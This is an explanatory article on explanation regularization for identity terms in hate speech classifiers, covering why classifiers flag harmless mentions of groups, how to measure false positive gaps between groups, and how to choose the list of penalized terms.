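# Explanation regularization for identity terms in hate speech classifiers

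## Why classifiers flag harmless mentions of groups

A hate speech classifier scores how likely a text is to attack people because of their race, religion, sexuality or membership of some other group. Websites use these scores to delete posts or to decide which ones a human moderator should look at first. Many classifiers give high scores to harmless sentences that merely contain an identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women". Explanation regularization is a training method that aims to correct this by computing how much each identity term contributed to the classifier's score and penalizing the classifier when that contribution is large.

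Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small neural network on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to recognize toxicity, which includes rude and insulting language as well as hate speech. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085, although neither sentence is insulting. Its overall accuracy was decent at 95.5%, but a program that called every comment harmless would have scored about 90%, because fewer than one comment in ten was toxic.

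### From labelled posts to a score

Training starts with posts that people have labelled. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, and labelled 2,027 of them as hateful. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of general text, by continuing its training on the labelled posts. BERT splits a post into words and pieces of words, puts a special marker in front, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers in which the numerical representation of each piece absorbs information from the others. A small final layer turns the marker's representation into two numbers, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". After each batch of posts, ordinary training computes a loss that grows with the error between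 these outputs and the human labels, and adjusts the network only to reduce that loss.

Someone must choose the score above which a post counts as hateful. A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of all non-hateful posts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

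On a test set of 1,586 posts, 372 of them hateful, the Gab classifier averaged about 70% precision, 67% recall and 68% F1 over ten training runs. These averages correspond to roughly 249 hateful posts caught, 123 missed and 107 harmless posts flagged, a false positive rate of around 9%.

Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors at a range of thresholds and found that F1 barely changed for some but fell sharply outside a narrow band for others.

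These figures don't show which harmless posts the classifier gets wrong. A classifier can have a respectable F1 even if most of its errors are on posts about one or two groups. An evaluation therefore also needs the false positive gap, which is the difference in false positive rates between texts that mention different groups.

### How the association arises

Hateful posts are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, a random sample as large as the Gab training set would contain about 70 hateful posts instead of 2,027, and annotators would read about 340 harmless posts for each hateful one.

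Researchers therefore look for hate speech where they expect to find it. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) reviewed six datasets that the field relied on and found that none came from pure random sampling. Some dataset builders had searched Twitter for words likely to appear in abusive posts, and others had picked Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse. Kennedy and colleagues sampled at random from Gab, but Gab has a high rate of hate speech, and their second source was Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

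Collections of this sort contain many posts that attack groups and few that just mention them in passing. In one of the six datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occur in abusive posts. The skew also appears in collections much closer to a random sample. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) counted identity terms in Wikipedia discussion comments and found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Since about a tenth of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. "Queer" was about five times as frequent in toxic comments as in the whole collection, and "homosexual" four times. For "black" the two shares were nearly equal (0.7% and 0.6%), and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. Because the skew varies between terms,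 the resulting errors probably differ between groups too.

The classifier then learns this skew as a rule during training. If most comments with "gay" carry the label "toxic", raising the score whenever the word occurs reduces the loss on many comments and increases it on a few. A network like BERT can use the surrounding words to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, but it needs examples in which the context reverses the label. Without enough of them, Dixon and colleagues write, the model has "no error signal" that would require the distinction. Liu and Avci found the effect in a trained network by computing each word's attribution, which measures how much it contributed to the prediction. Over their test set, "gay" had a mean attribution of 0.272, against an average of −0.002 for the whole vocabulary. In the network's internal representation of words, the nearest neighbours of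 "gay" were mostly swear words.

The usual test doesn't catch this, because the test posts normally come from the same collection as the training posts and share its skew. Wiegand and colleagues demonstrated the problem with topic words rather than names of groups. One popular Twitter dataset contains many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on it flagged 70% of a new random sample of 500 tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% of the sample was abusive. When the researchers deleted 25 such topic words from the data, F1 on the dataset's own test posts fell from 80.5% to 74.7%, because the shortcut had been raising the classifier's score.

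Identity terms are a harder case than "football" because their link to hate speech is partly genuine. Hate speech targets a group, and naming the group often makes a post easier to recognize as hate speech. A classifier goes wrong when it treats the mention alone as sufficient. Kennedy and colleagues' BERT classifier flagged a Gab post that called black people backward, but it also flagged a New York Times sentence lamenting ethnic hatred that is "black against black".

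### Who bears the cost

The harm depends on how a website uses the classifier's score. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, Dixon and colleagues argue, people will find it harder to discuss topics where they would naturally use the word "gay". If moderators instead read all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. If the site holds a batch of comments until moderators have read all of them, the order makes no difference and the classifier may not harm commenters.

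Wrongly flagging harmless posts is most worrying when the posts are deleted automatically. People who write harmless sentences about being gay or Muslim are presumably often gay or Muslim themselves, so a classifier meant to protect them ends up removing their posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati, et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led their creators to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. The same errors affect people who quote hate speech to answer it and members of a group who have reclaimed a slur.

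The rarity of hate speech makes the problem worse. Suppose a classifier with the error rates of the Gab example were run on 100,000 tweets, 290 of them hateful, in line with the estimate for 2022. It would catch about 194 hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 8,800 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of the tweets it flagged would be harmless. This is only an illustration, since the Gab rates would not carry over to Twitter exactly, but Tonneau and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real systems. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall on their representative sample. They also found that most of the harmless tweets near the top of the ranking were profane or aggressive without targeting any protected group. Identity terms are therefore only one of several sources of false positives, and eliminating the errors they cause would still leave many others.

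### Commercial services in 2024

Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, a free and widely used service for scoring comments. The industry has therefore known about the fault since 2017 at the latest. In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services had corrected it. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to five services and compared the results for eight groups. They used four datasets of labelled texts, each split equally between hateful and harmless examples. They ran the first two of their three experiments twice, some months apart, and got consistent results.

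Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, while HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and insinuation, and ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences with implicit hate. The auditors estimated how much each word contributed to the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen by masking words in the misclassified texts and recording how the score changed. The last column of the table lists the group names, excluding slurs, that were among the five most influential words for false positives in either dataset.

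| Service | Civil Comments: false positive rate | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen | Group-related words behind false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% | homosexuality, caucasian |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% | gay, arabic |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% | gay, christians, mormon, hindu |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% | gay, jews, muslim, chinese, christians |
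| Perspective API | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% | gay, queer, black |

"Gay" appears for four of the five services, and the fifth has "homosexuality". Every service flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. That dataset has the familiar skew, with 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms the auditors looked for labeled as hateful. Google's service produced the most extreme single result. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful.

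Error rates for texts about a group may be high because the group's name raises the score or because those texts are harder to classify. To separate the two, the auditors also swapped one word in a sentence, for example replacing a minority's name with that of the corresponding majority, and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and both sets of sentences, with "gay" adding 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for terms for women and black people, and terms for Latinos mostly lowered the score. Google's service showed no large effect for "Muslim" despite its many false positives on texts about Muslims. The auditors found this hard to reconcile and suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have been responsible.

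Two of the auditors then read a sample of 928 false positives and coded them by cause. Neutral statements in which the group's name alone raised the score accounted for 27% of the codes for Microsoft's service and 15 to 20% for Amazon's, OpenAI's and Google's, but only 6% for Perspective. Factual descriptions made up a further 9 to 35%. Jigsaw's early work on the problem may explain Perspective's low figure, but an outside audit can't confirm this. Between 2% and 13% of the supposed false positives looked hateful to the auditors, so some of the measured error comes from wrong labels in the datasets.

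The results describe services at one point in time, and some of those services are being retired. Perspective API will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027 in favour of a newer product. More recent evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues found in 2026 that, among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 and wrongly flagged 508, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the detectors they tested had similar trouble with this group. But the problem disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the results of the study they were replicating, and they attribute it to their own thresholds, which they had chosen to maximize F1 overall. A threshold that is best on average can evidently work very badly for a particular group.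 Prompted language models may behave differently. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that for four of these models, the differences in false positives between groups largely vanished when the texts differed only in the group named.

### The idea of the remedy

Designers can measure how much weight a classifier gives to certain words and train it to reduce that weight. The designer first lists the identity terms that should not by themselves make a text look hateful. During training, a program computes the attribution, or weight, of each listed word in each text and adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the attribution moves away from zero. Reacting to "gay" wherever it occurs now increases the loss, so the network has to rely on the rest of the sentence. When Liu and Avci trained their network this way, the score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141,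 and that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. For this pair of sentences, the training removed the false positive and nearly all of the difference between the groups, but on real posts one can shrink without the other.

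## Measuring false positives by group

To find out whether false positives have fallen, and whether the groups have moved closer together, a practitioner has to count errors separately for each group, before and after training with the penalty. This takes texts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, and a record of which group each text mentions. For a group g, the false positive rate is

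FPR(g) = flagged harmless texts that mention g / all harmless texts that mention g

The false negative rate, FNR(g), is the share of hateful texts mentioning g that the classifier misses. Every evaluation needs both this rate and the false positive rate, because a classifier that flags nothing has no false positives and no false positive gap.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues set it separately for each model at the equal error rate, where the false positive and false negative rates on an ordinary test set are equal. Other rules are possible, but the same one has to apply before and after training. Raising the threshold lowers every group's false positive rate, and often the gap between groups, even if the network's response to "gay" is unchanged. Comparing the two models at equal recall avoids mistaking this for an effect of training.

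### Two worked examples

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless posts about group A and 1,000 about group B. The table gives two possible outcomes of training with a penalty.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap | Ratio A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, before | 20% | 4% | 12% | 16 points | 5 |
| Example 1, after | 10% | 2% | 6% | 8 points | 5 |
| Example 2, before | 20% | 10% | 15% | 10 points | 2 |
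| Example 2, after | 15% | 2% | 8.5% | 13 points | 7.5 |

In example 1, the average and the gap both halve. Wrongly flagged posts fall by 100 for group A and 20 for group B, so most of the benefit goes to the group that was worse off. Yet a harmless post about A is still five times as likely to be flagged as one about B. The groups have therefore become more equal when measured by the difference between their rates, but not by the ratio. The difference shows how many more posts are wrongly flagged for group A, while the ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall. Ratios also become erratic when the rates are tiny. For example, 0.2% is four times 0.05%, but the gap is only 0.15 percentage points.

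In example 2, both groups are better off than before and the average falls by almost half, but the gap grows from 10 to 13 points because group B gains more. The result would look like a clear success if only the average were reported and a failure if only the gap were. The gap can also shrink without helping either group. If A stayed at 20% and B rose from 4% to 18%, the gap would fall from 16 points to 2. It is safest to publish the rate for every group so that readers can compute whichever comparison they care about.

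### Summaries for many groups

Dixon and colleagues tested about fifty identity terms, too many to compare pair by pair. They therefore added up each term's distance from the overall rate:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|

The sums run over all terms t, and FPR and FNR written without a term are the rates on the whole test set. FPED is the false positive equality difference, and FNED is the false negative equality difference. Both are zero when every term has the same error rate.

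The size of these sums is hard to interpret. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their original model and 52.94 after adding harmless Wikipedia text to the training data. No single difference can exceed 1, so one model tested on some fifty terms can't reach 74. The published figures presumably add up all ten training runs. If so, the average term was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the change and about 11 points after it. Comparing FPEDs from different papers is therefore risky unless both papers state what they summed.

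Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measured the distance from the group mean instead:

Disparity = Σ |FPR(g) − mean FPR of all groups|

The group mean gives every group the same weight, however many texts mention it. With two groups, the distances add up to the gap between their rates whether they are measured from the group mean or the overall rate. For example, rates of 20% and 4% each lie 8 points from their mean, which gives 16. With more groups, the choice can change the sum a lot. Suppose a test set has 800 harmless texts about group A, with a rate of 20%, and 100 each about B and C, with rates of 4%. The overall rate is 16.8%, close to A's, and the distances from it add up to 28.8 points. The group mean is 9.3%, and the distances from it add up to 21.3 points. Both sums also tend to grow with the number of groups, so a figure for three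 religions isn't comparable with one for two races. Dividing by the number of groups helps.

Small samples create gaps of their own. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries, including the average deviation and the variance between groups, overstate the true differences on average. For the variance, the exact relation is

expected variance between observed rates = true variance + average sampling variance

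where the sampling variance of a false positive rate is FPR(g) × (1 − FPR(g)) / n(g), and n(g) is the number of harmless texts about the group. Take a classifier that wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless texts about each of seven groups. With 50 texts per group, the highest and lowest observed rates will typically lie about 11 points apart, although the true gap is zero. With 2,000 texts per group, the spurious gap shrinks to about 2 points.

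The common way to put an error margin on such a figure is the bootstrap, which recomputes the figure on many random resamples of the test set. It can mislead here because resampling adds more sampling noise to the noise already in the figure. Lum and colleagues propose a variance estimate that subtracts both sources of noise. On a standard dataset of incomes from the US census, differences between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

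Wang and colleagues may have had the same problem. They had 2,000 test texts for each racial group in one dataset but only 200 for each religion in another. When they used the group gaps on a validation set to predict which models would have small gaps on the test set, they did no better than chance. So a practitioner who tries ten penalty strengths and keeps the one with the smallest gap may well be selecting noise.

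### Scores that do not depend on a threshold

Some websites use a classifier only to sort comments for moderators, and others change their threshold from time to time. For these uses, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures based on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 if the classifier ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 if it guesses. Borkan and colleagues divide the test set into texts that mention a group and all the others, which they call the background, and compute three versions of AUC.

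| Score | Harmless texts | Hateful texts | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | The classifier can't tell hateful from harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | mention the group | background | Harmless texts about the group outrank hateful texts elsewhere, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | background | mention the group | Hateful texts about the group rank below harmless texts elsewhere, so false negatives are likely |

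BPSN AUC matters most here. Borkan and colleagues computed it for an early version of Perspective's toxicity classifier on artificial sentences. For sentences containing "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the classifier ranked them almost perfectly among themselves. But the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about some other group more than half the time, and no single threshold could have worked for both sets of sentences. A later version, trained on additional harmless text, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

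These scores don't reflect shifts too small to change the ranking of hateful and harmless texts, so Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless texts about a group with harmless background texts. Their negative average equality gap is one half minus the probability that the background text scores higher. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero if neither tends to score higher. For "black" it was 0.26 in the early version and 0.32 in the later one, even though the BPSN AUC was 0.99 or better in both. Harmless sentences with "black" scored higher than other harmless sentences in roughly four out of five pairs, but still below nearly all toxic ones. This does no harm at a sensible threshold, but would cause false positives if the threshold were very low.

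Papers often condense the scores for all groups into one number. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) takes a plain average over identity terms. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset of that name, uses a power mean:

M = ((1/N) × Σ m(s)^p)^(1/p)

Here m(s) is the AUC for group s, N is the number of groups, and p sets how much weight extreme scores get. A negative p gives the lowest scores the most weight. Two groups with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 have a plain average of 0.78, but with p = −5 the result is 0.68. Neither kind of average measures the gap between groups. If every group had a BPSN AUC of 0.70, both averages would be 0.70 even though there was no gap, and either average can rise while the gap widens.

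### Swapping one group's name for another

The measures so far compare different texts about different groups. Individual unfairness compares a text with copies of itself in which another group's name replaces the original one. Wang and colleagues define it for a text x as

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the swapped copies x′|

where f is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the original text. For Liu and Avci's "I am gay", with "I am straight" as the swapped copy, the individual unfairness was 0.83 before training with the penalty and 0.003 afterwards. Averaging over all test texts gives a figure for the whole model.

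The measure needs no hate speech labels because it only compares predictions with each other, and it detects changes in score that don't cross the threshold. But without labels, it doesn't show whether the predictions are correct. A classifier that called everything hateful with the same confidence would have an individual unfairness of zero, the best possible score. Averaging over the copies can also hide differences. If a sentence scores 0.6 with "Muslim", 0.4 with "Christian" and 0.8 with "Jewish", the original with "Muslim" counts as perfectly fair because the average is also 0.6.

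Low individual unfairness doesn't guarantee a small false positive gap. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on comments that mention black or white people, and then again with copies of the training comments in which they swapped the groups. The swapping reduced average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the false positive gap rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points. A likely reason is that real comments about black and white people differ in more than the group's name. A model can ignore the name and still make more mistakes on comments about one group because of the topics, dialect or quotations common in them.

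### Template sentences and news articles

All of these figures depend on the test set. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), which also compares false positive rates between groups, warns that the measure leaves "significant wiggle room" depending on how the evaluator samples or generates the data. Adding a few hundred easy sentences about one group is enough to lower that group's rate.

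A template test set gives the evaluator the most control. Dixon and colleagues inserted their identity terms into frames such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___" to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same frames, a difference in results between two terms must come from the terms. The labels are clear and each group has enough examples. However, the sentences are short and simple, and few people write like that. A classifier may handle "I am a gay person, ask me anything" correctly and still flag a long comment about same-sex marriage. A designer can also unknowingly fit the classifier to the templates by adding similar sentences to the training data.

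Kennedy and colleagues wanted natural text, so they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing one of 25 identity terms, with equal numbers for each term. They assumed that no article was hateful except where it quoted somebody. This method requires no labelling, and news writing contains many neutral mentions of these terms. Because every article counts as harmless, accuracy on this set equals one minus the false positive rate. A model that flagged nothing would score 100%, so the evaluator has to test recall on other data.

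Kennedy and colleagues give one accuracy for all 25 terms, which measures false positives but can't show differences between groups. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the classifier flags 10% of the articles for every term, or that it flags half of the articles for five terms and none for the other twenty. The test set is balanced, with about 500 articles per term, so separate rates would be easy to compute. Anyone who repeats the test should report them, since this requires nothing extra.

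### Real comments labelled by group

Comments that people actually posted most closely resemble those a website will receive. Borkan and colleagues published 1.8 million of them with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of these, crowd workers also recorded which genders, religions, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities the comment referred to. These labels capture phrases that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

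On this data, both versions of Perspective's classifier looked worse than on the template sentences, and the groups differed more. The models tended to score harmless comments about black, gay and Jewish people too high, and did this least for comments about men, Christians and Asians. The template sentences had shown almost no ranking errors for "black". The later version had improved mainly on short comments, where its developers had added most of the new training text. An evaluation on templates alone would have missed most of these problems.

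Real comments have three drawbacks for measuring false positives by group. First, the groups differ greatly in size, with 53,429 comments about women but 1,291 about heterosexual people, so the sampling noise described by Lum and colleagues is much larger for some groups than for others. Second, the labels contain errors, which may be more frequent for some groups. Third, the comments differ in content. About 28% of those about gay people were toxic, against 14% of those about women, and the harmless ones may also be angrier or closer to the borderline for one group than for the other. A gap on real comments therefore shows that the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one group more often, but not that the group's name is the cause.

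### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite for finding which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 sets of short sentences, each testing one ability. Eighteen sets contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates that name one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers removed doubtful cases, leaving 3,728.

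In December 2020 and January 2021, the researchers tested two BERT classifiers, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services. The table shows error rates for some of the tests, calculated from the accuracies.

| Sentences | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions ("I live with two ___"): wrongly flagged | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
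| Positive mentions ("___ are great"): wrongly flagged | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate ("No ___ deserves to die"): wrongly flagged | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Quotations of hate that denounce it: wrongly flagged | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Reclaimed slurs: wrongly flagged | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| All hateful sentences: missed | 24% | 34% | 10% | 91% |

The neutral and positive mentions test for the fault that explanation regularization is meant to correct. Negated hate and quotations contain hostile words as well as the group's name, so reducing the weight of the name may not help with them. SiftNinja produced no false positives on neutral mentions, but this means little because it also missed nine in ten hateful sentences.

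Röttger and colleagues also compared accuracy between groups, using the same 421 sentences for each group with only the group's name changed. One BERT classifier got only 35% of the sentences about women right, compared with 69 to 74% for the other groups. This comparison is a poor measure of false positives because 325 of the 421 sentences are hateful, so the accuracy mostly reflects missed hate. Only 96 sentences per group are harmless, so each error on them changes a group's false positive rate by about one percentage point.

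Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only the absence of one weakness. The suite covers seven groups, and its sentences average nine words and appear without any surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the idea to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. The total false positive rates from the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

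### Identical sentences for seven groups

HateCheck's contents also vary between groups, and a November 2026 study by Wang and Song showed how much this can distort a comparison. They separated the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups from 132 that exist only for some. Those 132 include 81 with reclaimed slurs and 30 with harmless words that resemble slurs. In September 2026, they had four prompted language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) label the whole suite. All four were far better than the classifiers of 2020, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless sentences) between 95.3% and 96.6%.

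For the shared templates, Wang and Song computed each group's excess error:

Excess(g) = average over templates of [error for g − mean error for the other six groups]

The error is 1 if the model mislabels the sentence and 0 otherwise. A harmless template adds to the excess for black people if the model flags it only when it names them, but adds nothing if the model flags it for all seven groups, because the name then makes no difference.

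On the full suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 points. Eight of its 13 false positives for black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck contains for only some groups. False positives for gay people were also concentrated in sentences that the other groups lacked. On the shared templates, which contain no reclaimed slurs, the excess for black people was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the apparent gap thus came from the benchmark's composition. The remaining difference may be real, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

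The study also shows that a model can produce false positives without a gap between groups. MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate to denounce it, and these errors were spread evenly over the groups. All four models misclassified another 26 sentences, 24 of which insulted an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such abuse as not hateful because it attacks no protected group. These false positives are unrelated to identity terms and would disappear under a broader definition of hate speech.

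The results for missed hate were different, and measuring only false positives would not have revealed them. On hateful sentences that were identical except for the group named, Hy4 missed those about women 8.3 points more often than those about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 accepted "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which names sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly improve the results.

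The results from these four models do not show that false positive gaps are generally an artefact. The models made few errors on harmless sentences, which left little room for differences, and all of them came from Chinese developers. They were also prompted language models rather than classifiers fine-tuned on skewed data. In Hartmann and colleagues' word swaps, the name alone did raise the scores of commercial services for some groups. For a fine-tuned classifier, the excess error on shared templates is a good test of whether the name is responsible, but the rates on real comments are needed to estimate how many people it affects.

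## Choosing the identity terms

The penalty acts only on the words on the designer's list. An identity term missing from the list can keep raising the score, while a slur on the list may lose weight it should have. Kennedy and colleagues found candidates by checking which words a much simpler classifier relied on, then chose among them by hand.

### Ranking the words in the training data

The simpler classifier is a logistic regression on a bag of words, meaning that it ignores word order and looks only at which words a post contains. Each word in the post gets a value, which is higher if the word is frequent in that post and rare in the others (a scheme known as TF-IDF). Training then finds a weight for every word in the vocabulary, so that the following probability fits the human labels as well as possible:

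P(hate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w(j) × x(j))))

Here x(j) is the value of word j in the post, w(j) is its weight, and b is a constant. A word with a weight of 4 and a value of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of "hate" by e², or about 7.4, regardless of the other words in the post. The weights therefore show directly which words the classifier treats as signs of hate.

The next step is to sort the words by weight and pick out those near the top that name groups. Kennedy and colleagues describe this as a manual choice and do not say how far down the ranking they went, so another team could get a somewhat different list from the same data.

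The Gab list has 25 terms. The Stormfront list has only the 10 of these that also ranked high in a linear classifier trained on Stormfront, so it leaves out any group name that was prominent only on Stormfront. The table sorts the terms by subject.

| Subject | Gab list (25 terms) | Also on the Stormfront list (10 terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | muslim, muslims, islam, islamic, allah, jew, jews, jewish, religion | muslim, islam, jew, jews, jewish |
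| Race and nationality | white, whites, black, blacks, brown, africans, mexican, race | black, blacks, brown, mexican |
| Gender | women, woman, transgender | none |
| Sexuality | gay, lesbian, homosexual, homosexuality | homosexual |
| Politics | democrat ("democat" in the paper) | none |

Some entries are odd. "Race" and "religion" are categories rather than groups, "Allah" is a name for God, and "democrat" refers to a political party. Kennedy and colleagues explain that they wanted terms "identifying a group in general", not only social groups. "Democat" is presumably a misprint and is worth correcting when copying the list, because a search for the misspelling would find almost nothing.

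The Stormfront list lacks "white", "women" and "gay". People on a white supremacist forum probably often write "white" in posts that don't attack anyone, so the word is a weak predictor of whether a post is hateful. A list drawn from one website may therefore work poorly on another.

BERT may also rely on different words than the linear classifier does. Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's attribution in their fine-tuned BERT over the Gab test posts. "Mosques" ranked fourth and "Muhammad" fifteenth, but neither is among the 25 terms. A designer with a trained network can run the same check and consider adding such words.

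### Which words to include

The Gab list omits slurs, although they were among BERT's highest-ranked words, because a slur is real evidence of hate and a neutral group name usually isn't. After training with the penalty, the n-word still had the highest average attribution, and two slurs for gay men had risen from 37th and 9th place to 2nd and 4th. But a slur can lose weight even if it isn't on the list. One antisemitic slur fell from 3rd place to 93rd, perhaps because the network represents it much like "Jew", so that weakening one also weakens the other. Another drawback of omitting slurs is that the penalty doesn't directly address posts in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur.

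Word forms matter because a bag of words treats "Jew" and "Jews" as unrelated. The Gab list has both the singular and the plural for Jews, Muslims, women, and black and white people. But it has "gay", "lesbian" and "Mexican" without their plurals, and "Africans" without "African". If the program looks for exact matches, the penalty won't apply to "gays". Adding the missing forms takes a few minutes.

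BERT complicates this further by splitting less common words into pieces, so the program has to recognize all the pieces of a listed term and treat them as one unit. BERT's twenty highest-ranked words on Gab included "Niro" and "nitrous", which have nothing to do with hate speech, probably because BERT splits them so that they start with the same piece as the n-word. Penalizing a single piece could similarly affect unrelated words that contain it.

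Some identity terms have other meanings, so the penalty also applies to "black", "white" and "race" in sentences about a black car, the White House or a Senate race. This probably does little harm to the classifier, because the penalty is almost zero if the word contributes almost nothing to the score in such a sentence. Other meanings matter more when the evaluator collects a test set by keyword, as Kennedy and colleagues did with their news articles. An article about the White House may count as a harmless mention of "white", but a correct prediction on it doesn't show how the classifier treats text about white people.

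Whether to list majority groups depends on the aim. "White" and "whites" are the only majority terms on the Gab list, which has no entry for men, Christians or straight people, because the top of the ranking contains only words that raise the score. Such a list is enough for reducing false positives, since words that lower the score don't cause them.

Listing only the minority terms may not close the gap between groups. Suppose a harmless sentence would score 0.5 from its other words, "gay" adds 0.3, and "straight" subtracts 0.2. The sentence then scores 0.8 with "gay" and 0.3 with "straight". Removing the effect of "gay" alone lowers the first score to 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.2. Removing both effects closes the gap, but it also raises the score of the sentence about straight people from 0.3 to 0.5. A designer who wants equal treatment should therefore list the majority counterparts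 too and check that false positives for the majority don't rise too far.

The case for listing the names of political parties depends on whether the definition of hate speech covers political groups. The data that Kennedy and colleagues published with their code, described in *Official code release for ACL 2020 paper Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers*, have a label "pol" alongside labels such as "rel" and "gen", which appear to record whether a post targets a political, religious or gender group. If a website's rules don't cover parties, a party's name is no evidence of hate and there is a clear case for listing it. If the rules do cover parties, the name, like "Muslim", may help to identify an attack but shouldn't be enough to classify a post as hate speech. In either case it seems unwise to list only one party. "Democrat" presumably ranked high because Gab's users attack Democrats,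 and a penalty that leaves out "Republican" could create a new difference in how the classifier treats harmless posts about the two parties.

### Two lists organized by category

Liu and Avci used a list of 42 terms that covers sexuality, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, age and disability. It includes majority terms such as "straight", "male", "European" and "Christian". Only nine are also on the Gab list. Most are adjectives that fit a frame like "I am ___", so the list has "Jewish" but not "Jew" or "Jews". Some, such as "old", "straight" and "blind", have other very common meanings. "Queer" is on the list even though some people use it as a slur.

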